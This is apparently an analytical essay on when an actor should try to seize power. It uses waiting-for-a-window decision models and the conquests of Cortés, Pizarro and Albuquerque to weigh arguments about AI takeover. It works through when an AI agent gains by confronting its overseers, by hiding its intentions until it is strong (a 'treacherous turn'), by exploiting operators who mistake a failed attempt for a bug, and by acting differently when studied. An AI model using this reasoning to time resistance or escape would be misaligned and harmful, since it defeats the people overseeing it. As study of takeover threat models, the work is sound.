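The weak actor's break-even removal rate is 1.4 a year, so it should act at once if it expects to last less than about nine months. The strong actor would wait only if it expected to keep its position for more than a century, because a window adds so little to its chances.

Only the ratio of the removal rate δ to the window frequency λ matters, so halving δ helps a waiting actor as much as doubling λ. Either change raises the secure actor's chance from 10 to 15 per cent. Lasting access and good timing depend on each other because an actor that has lost its access cannot use a window, and without windows even permanent access leaves the weak actor's chance at only 2 per cent.

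When the removal rate δ rises from 0.2 to 2, the weak actor's chance of gaining power falls from 10 to 2 per cent, but the actor becomes more likely to try. At the lower rate, two thirds of weak actors lose their position without making an attempt, whereas at the higher rate all of them try immediately. A company that replaced its models every six months might face more attempts but fewer successes. That would be a good trade-off if failed attempts did little damage and gave people a warning.

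The result also depends on the assumption that failure is final. Suppose that the secure actor survives a failed attempt with probability s and can then go back to waiting. Acting now gives it a total chance of success of 0.02 + 0.98 × s × 0.10, which is higher than the 10 per cent from waiting if s is above 0.82. An AI system might be in that position if its operators mistook a failed attempt for an ordinary bug and restarted the system.

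Actors can also mistake a quiet year for a window. If half of the apparent windows are false, the secure actor sees one every five years instead of every ten, but an attempt during one succeeds only 16 per cent of the time. Its overall chance of success falls from 10 to 8 per cent. Defenders could lower it further by staging false windows.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) uses a model without windows of opportunity. At each time step, an AI agent earns a reward r, and people shut it down with probability p. The agent can confront them, for example by disabling their ability to shut it down, which removes that risk but reduces its total reward by C. If r is 1 and the agent gives each step 99 per cent of the weight of the step before, freedom is worth 100 before subtracting C. Staying under control is worth about 50 if p is 1 per cent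 and 91 if p is 0.1 per cent, so confrontation is the better choice when C is below about 50 in the first case and below about 9 in the second.

As long as p, r and C stay the same, this comparison has the same result at every step, and an agent that would ever confront people does so immediately. A window would be a temporary fall in C. The paper represents an aligned agent, one whose values rule out confrontation, by making C far larger than any possible gain. A war might reduce the practical part of C, but not the part that comes from the agent's values.

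### Waiting to grow stronger

An actor may also wait because its own abilities are improving. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) considers an AI system that could tamper with its own reward signal. People would shut the system down if they discovered the tampering, so it would have to wait, hiding its intentions and acquiring power, until it had a workable plan for taking over, and it could do all this without a war or a disaster.

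Suppose an actor's chance of success starts at 2 per cent and doubles every year, reaching 32 per cent after four years. With δ at 0.2, the actor has a 45 per cent chance of lasting that long, so its overall chance of success is 14 per cent. That is higher than the 10 per cent it could get if its abilities stayed the same and it waited for a window. A long period of good behaviour followed by a sudden attempt is therefore weak evidence for the timing claim, because growing ability alone could produce the same pattern.

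*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) considers both the growth of an AI system's power and the timing of its actions. It describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system that has pretended to cooperate turns against people once it concludes that it is powerful enough to overcome their resistance. Such a system could also time its attacks for when human coordination is most difficult. But a system that can already overcome resistance resembles the strong actor in the table. It might wait for a public holiday, when fewer people are watching, but it would have little reason to wait ten years for a war.

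### Rivals who might act first

An actor that waits may lose its chance to a rival. Hernán Cortés attacked the Aztecs even though he could easily have lost, because waiting might have let another European conquer them first. Competing groups of AI systems could have the same problem. The first group to seize lightly defended data centres would gain an advantage, but seizing them would start a conflict with people, perhaps before the group was strong enough to win.

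If rivals strike at a combined rate of ρ a year, and any strike ends the actor's own chances, waiting is worth

λ/(λ + δ + ρ) × p₁.

The secure actor should then stop waiting when ρ exceeds 1.2, as it does with five rivals that each strike at a rate of 0.25 a year.

Rivals may also be waiting for the same window. If only one of them can win, and each is equally likely to, they split the 10 per cent chance equally. Two rivals would have 5 per cent each, which is still better than acting now. With more than five, each has less than a 2 per cent chance, and waiting is no longer better than acting now.

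Even two patient rivals might act early if a failed attempt by either would lead people to shut down both. Each then does better to wait if the other waits, but to act if the other is about to act. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and a rumour can be enough to set off both attempts. If a failed attempt instead causes disorder without a shutdown, each would want the other to go first, because the surviving rival would have a 98 per cent chance of getting a window and a 30 per cent chance of succeeding in it, which gives a 29 per cent chance of success overall.

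Human collaborators could also lead AI systems to try to take power sooner. If a group of AI systems could raise its chance of success in ordinary times from 2 to 12 per cent by recruiting allies, it would have no reason to wait for a window of opportunity. Rivalry without such allies tends to produce early attempts with poor odds, so people might well defeat the first AI systems that tried to take power.

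### Brief strength and lasting institutions

An actor can use its temporary strength during a window to demand something that will last, instead of seizing everything at once. Acemoglu and Robinson (2001) explain the spread of the vote this way in *A Theory of Political Transitions*. In their model, a rich elite governs and a poor majority cannot vote. The elite has *de jure* power, which comes from formal institutions. Acemoglu (2026) notes in *Political Economy Lectures 8 and 9* that people without such power still have *de facto* power, because they can organise unrest or a revolution.

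In each period there is a probability s, below one half, of a recession. A revolution destroys part of that period's income, so the poor lose less by revolting in a recession. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the poor would never revolt in normal times but might in a recession. The elite would lose everything in a revolution, so in a recession it offers to tax itself and share the money. But the poor know that once the recession ends, so does the threat of revolution, and the elite will have no reason to keep paying. If the money they receive during recessions is not enough to satisfy them, the elite has to extend the vote. The typical voter is then poor, and sets taxes in normal times as well as in recessions.

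In a simplified example, the elite can transfer at most 10 units a year to the poor, everyone values next year at 90 per cent of this year, and a revolution would be worth 40 units to the poor. Suppose a recession comes one year in ten and the elite makes transfers only in those years. During a recession, the poor can then expect 10 units now and future transfers worth 9. The total of 19 is less than 40, so they would revolt. With the vote, they would receive 10 units every year, which is worth 100, so they would accept the vote instead of revolting.

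If recessions come four years in ten, the same temporary transfers are worth 46, and the elite can keep the peace without giving anyone the vote. A group that is often strong can rely on promises because it will soon be able to punish anyone who breaks them, but a group that is rarely strong has to obtain an institution, such as the vote, while it can. During the government's collapse, the agent in the ministry is in a position similar to the second group's. An official's promise to consult it in future would mean little once order returned, but credentials would continue to work.

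In a democracy, the elite can mount a coup, which also costs less during a recession. The result depends on how much a coup costs:

- If coups are expensive, democracy is secure and taxes stay the same.
- At a middling cost, the poor prevent a coup by lowering taxes during recessions.
- If coups are cheap, even a tax rate of zero does not prevent one, and the country alternates between democracy and elite rule.

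Inequality makes the last outcome more likely, because it leads voters to choose higher taxes, which gives the rich more to gain from a coup. Argentina moved in or out of democracy in 1930, 1946, 1955, 1973, 1976 and 1983, while Britain extended the vote in stages from 1832 to 1928 without a reversal.

This model supports the timing claim less than it may appear to. Recessions determine when a regime changes, but lasting features such as inequality and the cost of a revolution determine whether it changes at all. No number of recessions brings democracy where a revolution would be too costly, and elsewhere a recession is certain to come eventually. Timing would matter much more to a group that might disappear before the next recession, but Acemoglu and Robinson assume that both groups last for ever. They also assume that a coup or revolution always succeeds if enough people join, whereas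 real plotters cannot be sure that others will. A recession in their model lowers the cost of an attempt without making it more likely to succeed, so the model cannot measure how much a window raises the chance of success.

Acemoglu and Robinson also warn that announcing reforms can be dangerous. Land reform can make democracy safer in the long run by reducing inequality, but the prospect of it may provoke a coup while opponents still have the means to stage one. They suggest this happened in Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973. The waiting model has the same implication. If the weak actor learns that it will lose its position in a month, it has only about a 0.25 per cent chance of getting a window before then and succeeding in it, so it does better to act at once. An operator who plans to withdraw an AI agent's access may therefore be safer doing so without notice.

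Formal institutions may also be less durable than the model assumes. Fearon and Francois (2026), in *A Theory of Elite-Initiated Democratization, Illustrated With the Case of Myanmar*, argue that a constitutional veto does not by itself protect the old elite after a transition. They describe such transitions as power-sharing, in which the old elite keeps de facto control. *A brief explanation of the Myanmar coup* applies Acemoglu and Robinson's reasoning to the same country. It argues that the army wanted assurance that it would keep its monopoly on violence and its income from state industries, but an elected government could not credibly promise either. It also reports that the military regime once responded to a hurricane by dispersing refugee camps and banning humanitarian workers to stop people from organising. Rulers can thus treat a disaster as a possible window of opportunity for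 their opponents and try to close it.

An AI agent's credentials are the same kind of formal right. They are worth little if the people who control the servers can cancel them, unless the agent has become too useful or too well hidden to remove.

### What "timing decided it" can mean

Suppose that an attempt has the following chances of success:

| | No window | Window |
|---|---|---|
| Low capability | 1% | 5% |
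| High capability | 20% | 80% |

The window adds 4 percentage points for the weak actor and 60 for the strong one. Going from the weak actor in ordinary times to the strong actor in a window adds 79 points. If capability rises first and the window opens afterwards, the window accounts for 60 of these points, or 76 per cent. If the window opens first, it accounts for 4 points, or 5 per cent. Averaging the two results gives the window 41 per cent, but this is only a convention, because the table does not determine a single share for timing.

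Asking what would have happened otherwise also does not divide the successes into a share due to the window and a share due to capability. If neither a window nor greater capability ever prevents a success, then 75 per cent of the strong actor's successes in windows would have failed without the window, and 94 per cent would have failed with low capability. These figures add up to 169 per cent because most of the successes needed both.

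The geneticist Lewontin (1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, made the same point about genes and environment. If two men lay bricks, each man's contribution can be measured by counting his bricks, but if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to compare the volumes of mortar and bricks. Scientists often avoid this problem by asking how much of the variation among individuals in a population goes with differences in genes, and how much with differences in environment. Lewontin objected that the answer is "local", because it depends on which genes and environments happen to be common in that population.

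The chances in the table above show how large this effect can be. Suppose that half of all attempts take place in windows, whatever the actor's capability. The variance in the chance of success then divides as follows:

| Population | Capability | Window | Interaction of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine actors in ten are strong | 20% | 73% | 7% |
| One actor in ten is strong | 68% | 8% | 24% |

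Windows have exactly the same effect on each kind of actor in both populations, yet a historian would conclude that timing explained nearly all the differences in outcome in the first and hardly mattered in the second. Comparing different kinds of evidence can mislead in the same way. Coup plotters are all insiders, often of similar rank, so timing is likely to explain much of the difference between their results. Capability is likely to explain more of the difference between AI systems' results, because systems released a few years apart differ enormously in ability.

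A factor can explain 100 per cent of the differences in one set of conditions and be a poor guide to what would happen in another. Lewontin notes that differences in a trait may be entirely genetic in one population, but a simple change in the environment could alter the trait completely. Similarly, if developers test AI systems only in calm conditions, capability and access will explain all the differences in the results, but the developers will have learned nothing about how the same systems would fare in a crisis.

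Lewontin wanted scientists to study the *norm of reaction*, which lists the outcome for each genotype in each environment. The two-by-two table is a small example. Norms of reaction can cross. Among fruit fly larvae raised at three temperatures, some genotypes survived better than others at one temperature and worse at another. The ranking of actors could also change with their circumstances. An AI agent might be more dangerous than a band of armed rebels in most years but less dangerous during a long blackout, because it needs electricity.

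The exception is when the two causes add, so that each has the same effect whatever the level of the other. The effects in the two-by-two table do not add, but they come close to multiplying. The window multiplies the chance of success by 5 for the weak actor and by 4 for the strong one, while high capability multiplies it by 20 without the window and by 16 with it. These factors are more useful than shares of the variance, although they do not hold when the chance of success is already high, since a 90 per cent chance cannot be multiplied by four.

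Northcott extended Lewontin's criticism more than thirty years later, arguing that analysis of variance is the wrong tool for comparing the strength of causes. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, accepts that there is a problem but argues that Lewontin's examples do not clearly separate effects from the measurable factors behind them. A historian can make the same mistake by showing that revolutionaries did well in a certain year without identifying the cause. The year's effect might have come from a lost war, a food shortage or an unpaid army, and only some of these would help an AI system.

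### Openings that change nothing

Political scientists call a brief period that sets an institution on a lasting course a *critical juncture*. *What is a Critical Juncture?* (Soifer 2009) introduced the distinction between permissive and productive conditions. A window of opportunity is a permissive condition because it only loosens constraints. If several actors meet the same window and only one gains power, the window cannot explain why that one did.

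A single event can both allow an outcome to occur and help to bring it about. *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* treats these as two properties of an event. In the ministry, the government's collapse removes the staff who would have stopped the agent and also gives a tired official a reason to hand over more credentials.

Capoccia and Kelemen (2007), in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, define a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome. A juncture therefore does not have to end in change. If a government nearly falls and then recovers, the period was still critical. A scholar who studies only governments that fell will have a biased sample, as Machiavelli did when he listed successful founders.

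Their definition also separates a juncture from a tipping point, at which a slowly growing cause passes a threshold. A tipping point can look like a window because the change is sudden. If AI systems improved steadily until one of them could defeat all resistance, its takeover might happen in a week, but the cause would be years of improvement rather than anything special about that week.

To compare rival junctures, Capoccia and Kelemen propose a score that rises with the change in an outcome's probability and with how long the effect lasts relative to the juncture. If the probability rises from P₀ to P₁, the part of the score that measures this jump is

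(P₁ − P₀)/(1 − ln P₁).

A decision that raises the probability from 10 to 60 per cent scores 0.33, and one that raises it from 90 to 95 per cent scores 0.05. A choice made years before a takeover can therefore matter more than one made on the day. The formula is offered as an aid to thinking, since nobody knows the probabilities precisely enough for historians to calculate real scores. It still helps with cases like the ministry agent that takes control two years after the collapse. If the credentials it obtained during the collapse raised its chance of taking control from 1 to 50 per cent, the collapse was the critical period.

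### Evidence for and against the timing claim

The timing claim can be tested only over a stated range of actors and moments. Capability will always seem decisive if the actors compared are a street gang and an empire. Two colonels in the same army have similar capabilities, so timing will often seem decisive between them. A reasonable range covers the actors who might realistically make an attempt in the period under study. For that range, the claim is true if moving a typical actor from an ordinary moment to a window changes the chance of success more than replacing a weak actor with a strong one at the same moment.

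The clearest support for the claim would be an actor that failed in ordinary times but succeeded in a window with the same forces and access. Such pairs of attempts are rare, and actors often learn from the first attempt or return with more allies, which counts as a gain in capability or access. The claim would also gain support if weak and strong actors succeeded about equally often in the same window. If only strong actors succeeded, the window would be at most a permissive condition.

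This kind of evidence can seriously mislead when actors choose when to act. Suppose the strong actors in the two-by-two table have secure positions and wait for windows, while the weak ones cannot wait and act in ordinary times. An observer would see 80 per cent of attempts succeed in windows and 1 per cent outside them, and might credit windows with a gain of 79 percentage points. The true gain is 60 points for the strong actors and 4 for the weak. The best tests therefore use shocks that the actor neither caused nor foresaw, such as a failed harvest or a ruler's sudden death from illness.

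If most wars, disasters and collapses passed without anyone gaining lasting power, even though capable and willing actors were present, windows would have a much smaller effect than the famous successes suggest. The claim that windows matter would also be doubtful if attempts to gain power succeeded as often in calm years as in crises, after accounting for any access that the winners in calm years had gained in an earlier crisis.

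## The Spanish and Portuguese conquests as case evidence

Between 1506 and 1533, a few thousand Spanish and Portuguese soldiers overthrew the two largest empires in the Americas and seized several of the main ports of the Indian Ocean. Writers on AI takeover cite these conquests because the winners were few, far from home and fighting much larger powers. One explanation is that a modest advantage in weapons and skill can be enough to take over a large territory. Another is that the conquerors happened to arrive at unusually good moments, in which case the same men would probably have failed a few years earlier or later.

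### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, set out to refute the idea that an AI system could take over only if it became stronger than the rest of the world combined. He wrote the post from Wikipedia articles and warned readers that he was not a historian. It describes three conquerors:

- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Two years later he captured Tenochtitlan, the capital of an Aztec empire of several million people.
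- Francisco Pizarro entered the still larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took its emperor hostage.
- Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, helped to plan the seizure of strategic ports around the Indian Ocean in 1506 and, in Kokotajlo's telling, completed the plan by 1513.

Kokotajlo attributes these victories to better technology combined with strategic and diplomatic cunning, which came from experience. Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had been taking African ports for about a century, while the Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with Europeans. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had trained them to use his equipment and then left. An AI system might similarly take over with somewhat better software, planning and persuasion, without any miraculous weapon.

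Kokotajlo developed the point four months later in a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. He notes that the Spaniards' guns took two minutes to reload, that many of them swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, and that they were nearly destroyed several times. He describes a takeover as a diplomatic process. The newcomer persuades people to obey by looking like the ruler everyone else is about to obey, and by beating rivals one at a time, with each victory bringing allies for the next battle.

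He may understate the military gap. Horses, steel blades and tightly drilled infantry were ancient in Europe and Asia but new to Mexico and Peru, and arguably any one of them would have been decisive. If so, the American conquests involved a large advantage and are weak evidence about modest ones.

Most of Kokotajlo's figures are close to historians' figures, although Cortés reached the coast near Veracruz, not Yucatán, in April 1519. In *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, a review of the historian Matthew Restall's 2018 book of the same name, Cañizares-Esguerra writes that 250 Spaniards survived to enter Tenochtitlan. Estimates of the army that finally took the city differ more. Kokotajlo gives about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors, while EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans* gives about 500 Spaniards and 25,000 to 50,000 native warriors. By either count,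 the Spaniards, who ended up in charge, made up no more than about 2 per cent of the army.

### Barnett's objection and the 90 per cent dispute

Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI risk, objected that disease had made the Spanish victories in the Americas possible. Smallpox and other Old World diseases killed native people in enormous numbers but spared most of the Spaniards, who had usually survived smallpox as children. In Barnett's account, Cortés defeated an army whose chain of command had already collapsed, and Pizarro invaded an empire where smallpox had set off a civil war. Barnett also pointed to Africa, where people had the same immunity to Old World diseases as Europeans. Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African societies had no better weapons than the Aztecs or Incas.

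Kokotajlo replied that Africa might support his argument, because if malaria and other fevers kept Europeans out, their weapons and experience were never properly tested there. He also noted that Albuquerque had won without an epidemic. He still added a caveat to his conclusion, "In times of chaos & disruption, at least." He later withdrew the caveat, writing that he had read three long histories and that his original claims were correct. In a subsequent review of the post, he again judged the objection about disease largely mistaken.

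He is more cautious in his notes on one of those histories, by the nineteenth-century American writer William Prescott. There he puts Cortés's chance of winning without smallpox at definitely more than 10 per cent and possibly more than 50. Suppose Cortés's chance with smallpox was 80 per cent. The epidemic then multiplied his chance by 8 if it would otherwise have been 10 per cent, and by 1.6 if it would have been 50. A factor of 8 would be a good reason to keep the caveat.

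Much of the exchange with Barnett was about the power a state loses when disease kills 90 per cent of its people. Kokotajlo assumed a loss of about 90 per cent. If a force conquers a region 10,000 times its size, the disease then reduces the effective ratio to 1,000 to one, and the victory is still astonishing. Barnett thought that such a state has practically ceased to exist, because its people can no longer organise anything. Another reader put the loss of power at 99.9 per cent or more, which would reduce the ratio to 10 to one or less. Better weapons could then explain most of the victory.

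McCaa's *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (1994) compares accounts of the 1520 epidemic in Spanish and in Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language. It concludes that the epidemic killed between a tenth and a half of the people of central Mexico, perhaps near the middle of that range. The population fell by more than half, and in some regions by more than 90 per cent, over a century of epidemics, forced labour and heavy taxes, so the 90 per cent figure is wrong for the years of the conquest. These estimates depend on written accounts because physical evidence is scarce. Smithsonian Magazine's *Archaeologists Analyze How Diseases Impacted Indigenous Populations in the Americas* (2026) reports that archaeologists have not identified any mass burials from smallpox in the colonial period.

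If 30 per cent of the population died, Kokotajlo's method reduces the ratio only from 10,000 to one to 7,000 to one. Barnett's objection then depends on whether a loss of that size can destroy a society's ability to coordinate. There is some evidence that deaths and disorder made each other worse. McCaa describes a later smallpox epidemic among the Hopi of North America, in which 6 per cent of the patients who accepted nursing died, compared with 74 per cent in a settlement that refused it. In Mexico in 1520, whole households fell ill at once, and many people starved because nobody could bring them food.

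Kokotajlo suggested the Black Death as a test. It killed a comparable share of Europeans, and he guessed that it had not led to small bands of outsiders taking over European governments. The main kingdoms of western Europe did survive, but the plague struck their neighbours just as hard, whereas the Aztecs faced an enemy that was mostly immune.

### Mexico before and after smallpox

The order of events in Mexico makes it possible to separate some of the effects of smallpox from the rest.

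| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 1519 | Cortés lands near Veracruz |
| September 1519 | He fights the city-state of Tlaxcala, which then becomes his ally |
| November 1519 | He enters Tenochtitlan |
| April or May 1520 | Pánfilo de Narváez lands with a force sent to arrest him, and smallpox breaks out on the coast |
| 30 June 1520 | The Aztecs drive the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan |
| September or October 1520 | Smallpox reaches the city, where it lasts about 60 days |
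| About the start of December 1520 | The Aztec ruler Cuitláhuac dies of smallpox |
| January 1521 | Cortés returns to the Valley of Mexico |
| May to August 1521 | He and his allies besiege and take the city |

Most of the smallpox dates come from McCaa. Guevara Flores and Torres Barragán (2020) put Narváez's landing in March, but they agree that the disease took several months to reach central Mexico.

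Cortés therefore entered the capital without any help from smallpox. Kokotajlo took this as strong evidence for his view, because he believed Cortés then ruled Mexico for several months through the captive emperor Moctezuma. Historians disagree about whether he did. In Discover Magazine's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire*, the archaeologist David Carballo says some sources portray Moctezuma as something of a Spanish puppet by 1520. Restall argues, according to Cañizares-Esguerra, that Moctezuma was not a puppet and kept the Spaniards in his palaces, near his zoo and gardens, as curiosities that added to his majesty. If Restall is right, Cortés had hardly any power to lose. In either case, Cortés's first attempt ended in a rout before smallpox reached the city.

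Cortés's second attempt to take Tenochtitlan succeeded after the smallpox epidemic, but we can't attribute the different outcomes of June 1520 and August 1521 to smallpox alone. Narváez's men had joined him before the June 1520 defeat, but further reinforcements reached him afterwards in Tlaxcala. In the second attempt he also had 13 boats on the lake around the city and more native allies.

The smallpox epidemic did most of its political damage by killing leaders. Cuitláhuac had organised the expulsion of the Spaniards and was rallying other cities against them, but he died after ruling for only 80 days. A new Aztec ruler normally raided subject towns to establish his authority. His young successor, Cuauhtémoc, had no time to do so, and Cortés won the towns over one by one, often by negotiation. Cortés also claimed that native lords had asked him to choose replacements for dead chiefs. Smallpox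 killed Cortés's allies too, including Maxixcatzin, a ruler of Tlaxcala, but he had already persuaded his people to stay loyal to the Spaniards.

Tenochtitlan held out for almost three months, so its defenders could still coordinate. The alliances around the city broke down much more completely. The Aztecs lost far more power than the number of deaths would suggest, but they still functioned as a state. This outcome falls between the two sides' assumptions about the 90 per cent.

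#### Grievances that were already there

Cortés would have found few allies if the Aztecs had been popular. Carballo argues in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the conquest would have been impossible without native allies. The most important were the Tlaxcaltecs, who had resisted the Aztec empire for decades. They supplied food, local knowledge and tens of thousands of experienced warriors, and they sheltered the Spanish after their defeat in June 1520.

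Tlaxcala's hostility toward the Aztecs is better described as a permissive condition for the Spaniards than as a window of opportunity. It had lasted for decades, and an invader who landed ten years earlier would probably have found it too. For Tlaxcala, however, the Spaniards' arrival was a window, because its leaders had long wanted to defeat the Aztecs and the newcomers had horses and steel.

Restall goes further, arguing that the Tlaxcaltecs chose the route to Tenochtitlan and planned the massacre at Cholula, a city that had deserted them for the Aztecs, and that the final siege was a war between native factions that Cortés did not control. Carballo argues that the Spaniards, and not Tlaxcala, ended up with the empire because the allies had expected a different kind of victory. Native empires usually taxed defeated cities and left them to govern themselves, whereas Spain intended to rule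 directly. Tlaxcala did keep some autonomy for the rest of the century. An AI system's human allies could make the same mistake if they assumed that it wanted what a human partner would want.

#### Whether smallpox was a matter of timing

The smallpox epidemic was luck for Cortés, who neither planned it nor waited for it. It arrived with a rival who had landed to arrest him. But Europeans were almost certain to bring smallpox to Mexico eventually, since it was already spreading in the Caribbean by 1518 and expeditions from there would probably have carried it over within a few years. An opening that invaders bring with them, even by accident, is more a part of their capability and access than a matter of timing. An AI system that could create a pandemic would not need to wait for a crisis, and Barnett's own lesson from the conquests was that people should study how AI systems might create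 one.

### Peru after the civil war

Pizarro had a much clearer window of opportunity. When he reached the Inca emperor Atahualpa at Cajamarca in November 1532, Atahualpa's generals had just defeated and captured his half-brother Huáscar in a war for the throne. The main fighting was over, but Atahualpa's armies were occupying a hostile capital, Cuzco, and many people there saw the Spaniards as a way to get rid of him. If Pizarro had arrived a few years earlier, he would have faced a united empire, and if he had arrived a few years later, the empire might have reunited.

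Barnett blamed smallpox for the war because it supposedly killed the previous emperor, Huayna Capac, and his chosen heir. *Demographic Collapse of Native Peoples*, a 1993 British Academy paper, treats smallpox's arrival before Pizarro as well documented, and PBS's *The Conquest of the Incas* dates the emperor's death from smallpox to spring 1528. But *Why Blame Smallpox?* (McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez, 2013) calls the evidence for any smallpox epidemic in the region before 1558 thin and contradictory, and notes that few chroniclers clearly name the disease as the cause of Huayna Capac's death. Genetic evidence has not settled the matter. According to Archaeology Magazine's *Smallpox Virus Detected in Inca Remains Came from Europe* (2026), researchers recovered the virus from two mummified Incas in northern Chile, but the remains date from some time between 1492 and 1631.

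Barnett's case depends on smallpox having caused the civil war, but the timing claim doesn't, because a disputed succession weakens an empire regardless of what killed the last emperor.

The ambush at Cajamarca is still the best single piece of evidence for Kokotajlo's argument. Pizarro's 168 men killed Atahualpa's unarmed attendants and seized him while his army was camped nearby. They had surprise, horses and steel, and Atahualpa did not imagine that they would attack. The civil war mattered more in the following months, when the Spaniards needed allies to take Cuzco and hold it.

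The Spaniards also kept the country after the window had closed. Manco Inca, whom they had installed as a puppet ruler, escaped and led a large rebellion. He destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco. By then the Spaniards had a fortified position, native supporters and a supply route by sea. Like the ministry agent that kept its emergency credentials, they had turned a brief opportunity into lasting access.

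### The Indian Ocean without a plague

Albuquerque matters so much to Kokotajlo's case because he had no help from plague or civil war, and some of his enemies had more cannons. Barnett replied that Albuquerque captured only trading ports, not whole civilisations. The Portuguese wanted ports, and their advantages were suited to taking them. Their ships were stronger than most others in the region and could bring guns and supplies to any harbour, but could not follow an army inland.

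Albuquerque did use openings, though smaller ones than an empire-wide epidemic. In 1510 a local privateer named Timoji told him that the sultan who ruled Goa had died, the heir was young and the city was weakly defended. Albuquerque took Goa within weeks, lost it in May when the new sultan arrived with a large army, and took it back in November. Deaths, successions and absent armies were common in a region with many rulers. A fleet that could stay at sea and choose its target would eventually find such an opening, so lasting naval access made good timing much easier.

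### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo defended his choice of cases by denying that the conquistadors had a few successes among many failures. He found Albuquerque by predicting a third story like those of Cortés and Pizarro and then looking for one. That was a fair test of whether more successes existed, but it could not show how many attempts had failed. When a listener at his talk asked about failures, he estimated that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Others failed against organised opponents.

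| Expedition | European force | Epidemic among opponents | Local allies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernández de Córdoba, Yucatán, 1517 | About 110 | None known | None | Maya warriors killed about half |
| Cortés, Mexico, 1519–20 | About 500, later more | Not yet in the capital | Tlaxcala and others | Expelled with heavy losses |
| Cortés, Mexico, 1521 | 500 to 1,000 | Yes | Tens of thousands | Conquest |
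| Narváez, Florida, 1528 | About 300 | None known | None that lasted | Four of the 300 reached Mexico |
| Pizarro, Peru, 1532–33 | 168, later more | Uncertain | Many, mostly after the ambush | Conquest |
| De Soto, Florida and inland, 1539–43 | More than 600 | Uncertain | Few that lasted | No territory held |
| Albuquerque, Goa, 1510 | More than 1,000 | None known | Timoji's followers | Taken, lost and retaken |
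| Albuquerque, Aden, 1513 | More than 1,000 | None known | None inside the city | Repelled |
| Portuguese fleets, southern China, 1521–22 | A few ships each year | None known | None of importance | Repelled twice |

Francisco Hernández de Córdoba was fatally wounded after landing his men at Champotón, on the west coast of Yucatán, and died soon after returning to Cuba. Cortés sailed along the same coast two years later and fared better. Smallpox helped neither of them there, but Cortés had nearly five times as many men, had horses, and soon gained a capable interpreter, Malintzin. Greater capability explains the difference in their results better than timing does.

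The Florida expeditions are harder for Kokotajlo to explain. Hernando de Soto had been one of Pizarro's captains at Cajamarca, so he had the experience that Kokotajlo considers important, and he brought more than three times as many men as Pizarro. He took chiefs hostage, as Pizarro had done with Atahualpa, but each chief ruled only a small area. He died on the journey in 1542, and about half of his men reached Mexico. Cortés and Pizarro had taken over existing systems of taxes and labour, but Florida had none of that size.

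The failed attack on Aden contradicts the claim that Albuquerque had completed his plan by 1513. He needed the city to control the entrance to the Red Sea. He had the same skill as a commander, the same type of ships and about as large a force as at Goa, but his scaling ladders broke under the weight of his soldiers. The garrison drove back those who had climbed the walls, and he left. Muslim merchants continued to trade through the Red Sea.

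In China, the Portuguese met a large state with a working government and a strong coastal fleet. The Zhengde emperor's death in April 1521 did not give the Portuguese an opening. The new government dismissed their embassy and ordered the foreigners to leave, and Chinese fleets defeated them that year and the next. The Portuguese settled in Macau in the 1550s only because local officials allowed it.

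These cases are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate. They suggest that local allies and a central authority worth capturing distinguish the successes from the failures better than disease does. Some of the divisions that produced allies were brief, as in Peru, while others had lasted for decades, as in Mexico. The failures also show that the usefulness of the same European advantages depended heavily on where the invaders used them.

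### What follows for AI

The conquests show that an actor need not begin with more power than everyone else combined. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI takeover could likewise be a conflict between two groups of people, one of which has AI advisers. The advisers would gradually become the real rulers, using people who obeyed them to suppress those who didn't. This route is plausible, and the record of failed expeditions doesn't rule it out.

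In his later review, Kokotajlo criticised Carlsmith for putting the chance of takeover at only 40 per cent even if power-seeking AI systems had already escaped control and caused a trillion dollars of damage. The three conquests are a reason to take such scenarios seriously, but they can't support a particular probability. They are also weaker evidence than three independent cases would be, because the conquerors came from neighbouring countries in the same generation, and Pizarro learned directly from Cortés. Kokotajlo reasonably concludes from this clustering that luck or individual genius is unlikely to explain all three. But the shared cause could have been ocean-going ships rather than a modest advantage in skill. Ships let Europeans reach many states and profit from whichever ones were vulnerable.

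The Aztecs and Incas also knew almost nothing about their attackers. Kokotajlo contrasts them with Japan in the 1850s, which was far behind in technology when American warships arrived but had followed foreign events through its trade with the Dutch. Japan avoided conquest and modernised, though he doubts that better information was the main reason. AI developers can study their systems before deploying them. This gives them a considerable advantage over Moctezuma, provided that the systems do not behave differently when they are being studied.

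Kokotajlo's best defence of his original conclusion is that the caveat hardly weakens it, because civil wars, rebellions and wars between great powers are common. That was true for Spain. The Maya could defeat Hernández de Córdoba, but they could not cross the sea and close the ports of Cuba, so new expeditions came in each of the next two years. If each expedition had a 20 per cent chance of success, five would have had a 67 per cent chance of producing at least one conquest. People who discover that an AI system has tried to seize power may be able to shut it down, revoke its credentials and inspect every copy. A system whose operators can do that may get only one attempt, and it may not still be running when the next civil war begins.

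## The same actor at two different moments

Comparing a failed attempt with a later success by the same actor rules out some explanations. Cortés had much the same courage, ambition and background in both attempts to take Tenochtitlan, so these can't explain why only the second succeeded. But his forces and the condition of the city had changed in between.

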